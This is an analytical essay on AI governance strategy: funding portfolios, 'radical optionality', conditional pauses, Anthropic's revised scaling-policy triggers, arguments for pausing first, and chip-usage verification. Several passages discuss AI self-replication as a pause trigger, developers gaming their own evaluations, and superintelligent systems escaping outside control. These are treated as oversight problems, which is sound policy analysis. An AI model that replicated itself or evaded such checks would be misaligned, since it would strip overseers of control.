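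Funders come closest to steering how a field spreads its bets. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) argues that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Its example is MIRI, whose work was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. The post recommends that grantmakers keep diversifying, and mentions choosing by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. A lottery would at least prevent the same few judges from applying the same view of the world to every grant.

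That is a serious risk in a field with few donors. According to Hamamoto, for example, the AI Futures Project gets most of its money from one fund and one major individual donor. If a handful of people who know each other choose most of the projects, twenty organisations may represent far fewer than twenty separate bets. Funders could reduce this risk by asking each applicant which facts its plan depends on and which other groups' plans it would make harder. Convergence Analysis already encourages organisations to state their theories of victory openly when appropriate, and wants someone to map which of them are compatible.

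Other people doubt that anyone will coordinate the field. According to a commenter's summary, *Path to Victory* predicts no central planning, only scattered groups that each contribute building blocks. The commenter objects that this describes how a plan might emerge but doesn't supply one. Scattered groups can develop inspection technology or train negotiators without a common plan, but they can't easily notice when nobody is working on an essential piece, and they can't stop a group whose bet endangers the rest. A funder can withhold its own money from such a group, but a company or a government can carry on without that money.

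Researchers are harder to reallocate than money. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science can help distribute researchers among methods, but that reassigning them is difficult in practice, which makes training and recruitment important. Kitcher's model suggests that laboratory heads can help when an approach needs a critical mass, because they can move a whole team at once, while a researcher who switches alone achieves little. Directors of AI policy institutes could do the same.

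If the United States and China began serious talks about a treaty, the field might need to give up much of its diversity within months, since a campaign for a treaty succeeds only when enough groups join. An expert on data-centre inspections could start work at once, while a specialist in one company's internal safety rules might need a year to retrain. Funders who want the field to be able to converge later could pay for that retraining now, while the specialists keep their current jobs.

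## Preparing decisively while leaving the endgame open

Governments can spend heavily on readiness now and choose an endgame later. Paying specialists to retrain before anyone needs them is a small example of this strategy. Supporters hope it will let governments act decisively when they need to, without staking everything on one world model.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, set out this strategy in April 2026 in *Radical Optionality*. They make four assumptions:

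1. Somebody may well develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology that matters so much to national security.
4. Competent institutions take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

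They conclude that governments should prepare to regulate without regulating much yet. AI companies would report sensitive information to the federal government and publish the rest, and auditors would later check it. The burden would be light. For example, an abandoned rule from the Biden years would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Whistleblowers could report serious dangers even when nobody had broken a law.

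Governments would also hire more experts than their current work requires, and might keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. They would help AI companies protect their models from theft, because a government cannot control a model once a foreign power has stolen it.

Winter and Bullock want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of one of the world's leading models. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to leave state AI laws alone until it has decided on federal rules.

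They think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on all this. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, the 5 per cent chance of success would justify its cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion programme, success would have to be worth $20 trillion, about a sixth of what the world produces in a year. This is plausible if the programme makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely, but not if it only improves matters slightly.

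Money is easier to find than political influence or expertise. A senator who spends a year getting a whistleblower law passed has less influence left for the next bill, and few experts can do the work. Governments therefore still have to decide which preparations to make first, and that depends partly on which endgames they think they may need.

### The case against early bans

Winter and Bullock reject the argument that the same enormous stakes justify slowing AI companies down. They think slowing down also carries high stakes, since powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and a richer society can spend more on avoiding catastrophes. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the overall danger while authoritarian states carried on. Someone who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence would reject the first argument, because such a system would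 deliver none of those benefits.

They also argue from history that governments are bad at predicting technology and that early rules are hard to change. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping of music, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future anyway, so they ask people who want one to support their measures in the meantime.

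Slow lawmaking is also a problem for Winter and Bullock's own strategy. By their count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A government could collect excellent information and hire excellent people, yet still wait years for the legal power to act on what they found. Winter and Bullock want flexible authorities, but their detailed recommendations include no power to stop a dangerous training run at short notice, and they deliberately left out wider emergency powers.

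### Misuse of new powers, and other objections

Winter and Bullock explain this choice when they answer the objection that governments might use their new capacity to punish enemies or entrench themselves. In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of War appeared to be abusing powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries. Yet officials might need those powers, such as the power to force a company to change a model, if an AI system became dangerous. Winter and Bullock see no full solution, but they suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and favour measures that protect citizens without making it easier to threaten them.

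Some critics worry that regulators who are given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures involve gathering information and hiring people, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Others object that fast-moving agencies bypass the public. Winter and Bullock answer that an unprepared government is more likely to launch a secretive crash programme, which would be much less democratic. To those who would leave regulation to private bodies, they point out that somebody has to license those bodies, and that only a government can compel a company that refuses to cooperate.

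Bullock (2026), restating the argument in July, concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers. A reader of AI Frontiers, which published the piece, noted that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which would make it harder to build an expert staff. Another reader objected that the strategy assumes governments will know when to exercise their options, but many small harms may accumulate without an obvious moment to act.

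### Conditional pauses

Planners can try to fix that moment in advance with a conditional commitment, which specifies a trigger and the response that will follow. Winter and Bullock mention such rules as one way to keep the law flexible.

A 2023 debate about whether to stop AI development produced an early case for conditional pauses. Under this proposal, developers would have to stop making a system more capable once it reached a set level of risk on standard tests, with a margin for error. They could continue only after producing enough evidence that the danger would not arise. One possible trigger was an AI completing, with 80 per cent reliability, 80 per cent of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own.

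The proposal had several advantages over an immediate pause. Researchers would have more powerful models to study when the pause began. The pause might also last longer, because evidence of danger would strengthen the will to continue it. More people could support the proposal, since few would defend building a system that tests had shown to be very dangerous. Nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing, which would also help it win support.

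An advocate of a conditional pause conceded that an unconditional one is easier to explain and harder to game, but did not expect the leading companies to game the rules soon, because they cared at least somewhat about safety. A critic replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments would have to start negotiating long before the conditions for a pause were met.

### How Anthropic revised its triggers

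Anthropic adopted a company version of this idea in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The table lists some later changes, mainly from the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | What Anthropic did |
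|---|---|
| October 2024 | Made the ability to replicate autonomously a prompt for further testing, where it had been an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards |
| May 2025 | Activated its stricter safeguards, having narrowed the security standard that month to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate |
| July 2026 | Specified that its threshold for automated AI research is not met if AI merely keeps overall progress steady |
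| November 2026 | Declared that threshold met |

The company did keep one important commitment. When its models approached the threshold for helping people make biological weapons, it could not show whether they had crossed it, but it introduced the safeguards anyway, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original one.

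Anthropic (2026) explained in February why it was abandoning other parts of the policy. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong case that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models were available. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for a company to achieve alone.

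Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who welcomed more flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This disappointed people who had taken the pledge literally. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

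The pledge had never been absolute. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that its escape clause at first covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They were initially rather negative about the change, and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they conclude that being honest about the constraints is better than making a promise the company would not keep.

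Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Competitors are often only months behind, so the promise may rarely apply.

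### Who decides that a trigger has been met

The threshold Anthropic declared met in November concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. One way to meet it is for the rate of progress to double, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, if developers would normally make training nine times more effective in a year, through more computing power and better algorithms, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in the same year.

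In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for anyone to measure in AI progress. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had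 crossed it.

Anthropic settled the matter on 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing. It based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This is sensible in principle, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already over. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

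The planned responses include steps other than a pause, such as recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search those records for threats, and trying ambitious new security methods. Anthropic also planned to become better than its paid outside testers at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal for its biological weapons filters in October, almost three months early.

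Williams and Freund describe an incentive that makes this sequence less surprising. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Once the required response was milder, it declared a threshold met based only on expectations. One case can't prove that the milder response led to the declaration, but a company that judges its own models will always find it easier to admit reaching thresholds that require only a mild response. A commitment to a drastic response therefore needs an outside judge with access to the evidence.

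Repeated testing creates a similar problem. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time. If a developer can run three independent versions of the test and rely on the best result, the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to 66 per cent. A rule that fixes the test and the number of attempts beforehand would prevent this, but it might soon leave developers with an outdated test.

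Companies can also pause without a trigger. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei adds that the company would stop building AI altogether if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. This conditionally commits the company to a decisive response, but he names no test that would lead it to that conclusion.

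### Whether a pause has to come first

All these approaches let development continue while people prepare. Some critics think this gets the order wrong.

Eric Drexler bases his case against an AI arms race on uncertainty, and he also wants to keep options open. He has written that planners neglect the scenarios in which success is possible, because a scenario with several unprecedented successes looks unrealistic.

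A supporter of the campaign group PauseAI published a reply to Drexler's case for options. The writer accepts that people can control AI systems with a narrow enough purpose, but thinks Drexler hopes to use each generation of controlled systems to control a more capable one, and considers that chain unstable. The writer argues that at some point a system will be too capable for outside control, and its own goals will have to be safe on the first attempt. In the writer's view, researchers need time to develop and test a theory of how to achieve that. The writer wants superintelligence eventually, and for that reason wants a treaty to pause first.

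This reverses the usual argument about keeping options open. If nobody can undo the creation of a misaligned superintelligence, a pause preserves more choices than continued development does. Drexler could answer that a pause preserves them only if it holds, and that attempting one too early might provoke the race it is meant to prevent. The reply includes little about how governments would reach the treaty or keep to it. It is a stronger argument for setting limits before the later steps in the chain than for stopping all AI development today.

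*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a more detailed sequence. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing.

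Lifland's plan is also conditional, but its default is the reverse of Winter and Bullock's. Their strategy lets development continue unless somebody shows that a government must intervene, while Lifland's stops it unless somebody shows that a deal is impossible. When the evidence is as ambiguous as it was for Anthropic's thresholds, the default will probably decide what happens. People could argue away Lifland's trigger too, since an impatient president could declare the talks a failure after a month. Anthropic has warned that stopping alone could backfire if less cautious developers carry on, but it has also asked for a prepared way to slow or pause (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

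### What rivals conclude from preparation

A government that is only preparing still affects what other governments expect. Winter and Bullock recommend better security at AI companies because it keeps a government's choices open, but it also takes choices away from rivals. China would find it harder to copy American models or to sabotage a project that threatened it, and might conclude that the United States was getting ready to dominate.

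Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington wants a monopoly. They think it is 90 per cent likely to harden its data centres if it does, and 60 per cent likely if it doesn't. When they see the hardening, they should raise their estimate that Washington wants a monopoly to 39 per cent. Suppose they also see American researchers publishing methods that would let China inspect American data centres, which they consider 20 per cent likely if Washington wants a monopoly and 60 per cent likely if it doesn't. If the two signals are independent, their estimate should fall to about 18 per cent.

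The numbers are invented, but they suggest that governments should choose preparations as a package. Security measures alone make a race more likely, while adding inspection technology may leave rivals less worried than they were at the start. Every package favors some endgames over others. One that makes a treaty easier, for example, also makes it harder to persuade voters that a race is unavoidable.

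### Checking what chips are used for

Technology for verifying how AI chips are used is a good case for comparing the open strategy with a committed one, because a halt, an international monopoly and paced development all require it.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one design in 2023, in which each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. They would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of the registered chips. If 1 per cent of those chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent had, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000.

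The endgames need somewhat different versions:

| Endgame | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|
| Halt | Nobody is training a model above the limit, although people may still run existing models |
| International monopoly | Nobody outside the joint project is training advanced models, and the project obeys its members' rules |
| Paced development | Developers stay within limits on training, and on using AI to improve AI |

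The last of these is probably the hardest to check. A chip running a permitted model for a customer looks much like a chip running the same model to design its successor. Inspectors would probably need to be inside Anthropic, for example, to confirm that it was keeping to its 14-day wait. But all three endgames need a chip register and records that owners can't falsify, so engineers can start on both without knowing which endgame governments will choose.

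Designers need to start early because they have to build the inspection features into new hardware, let hostile experts attack those features, and convince each government that a rival hasn't hidden a back door. They also have to limit what inspectors can see, because a tool that revealed everything a chip was doing would let governments spy on companies and their customers.

Winter and Bullock omit chip verification from their recommendations, which mostly concern what a government can do at home or with its allies, but their reasoning strongly supports it. Employing 500 specialists at a generous $1 million each, roughly ten times as many as now work in the field, would cost $500 million a year, which is very little for a government that takes their argument about spending seriously.

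Someone committed to a halt, like MIRI, would go further and start inspections immediately with existing methods. A planner who wants to keep the endgame open would pay for research into several designs but might hesitate to require any of them, because that would burden chipmakers and AI companies before anyone had shown a need.

That hesitation could make verification much harder. Suppose that each year the world's stock of AI computing power doubles and better algorithms triple what each chip can achieve. If governments wait two years before requiring verification in new chips, there will be four times as much unverified computing power, and each unit of it will do nine times as much, making the unverified stock 36 times as useful to a secret project as it is today. Old chips wear out, and inspectors could still move many of them into monitored facilities, but they would have far more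 chips to find.

Governments could combine research with a delayed mandate. They could fund several designs for making chips verifiable now, publish them so that rivals can test them, and pass a law that requires the best one in all new chips from a fixed date unless the legislature votes to postpone it. New chips would then become verifiable even if politicians failed to agree on anything further.
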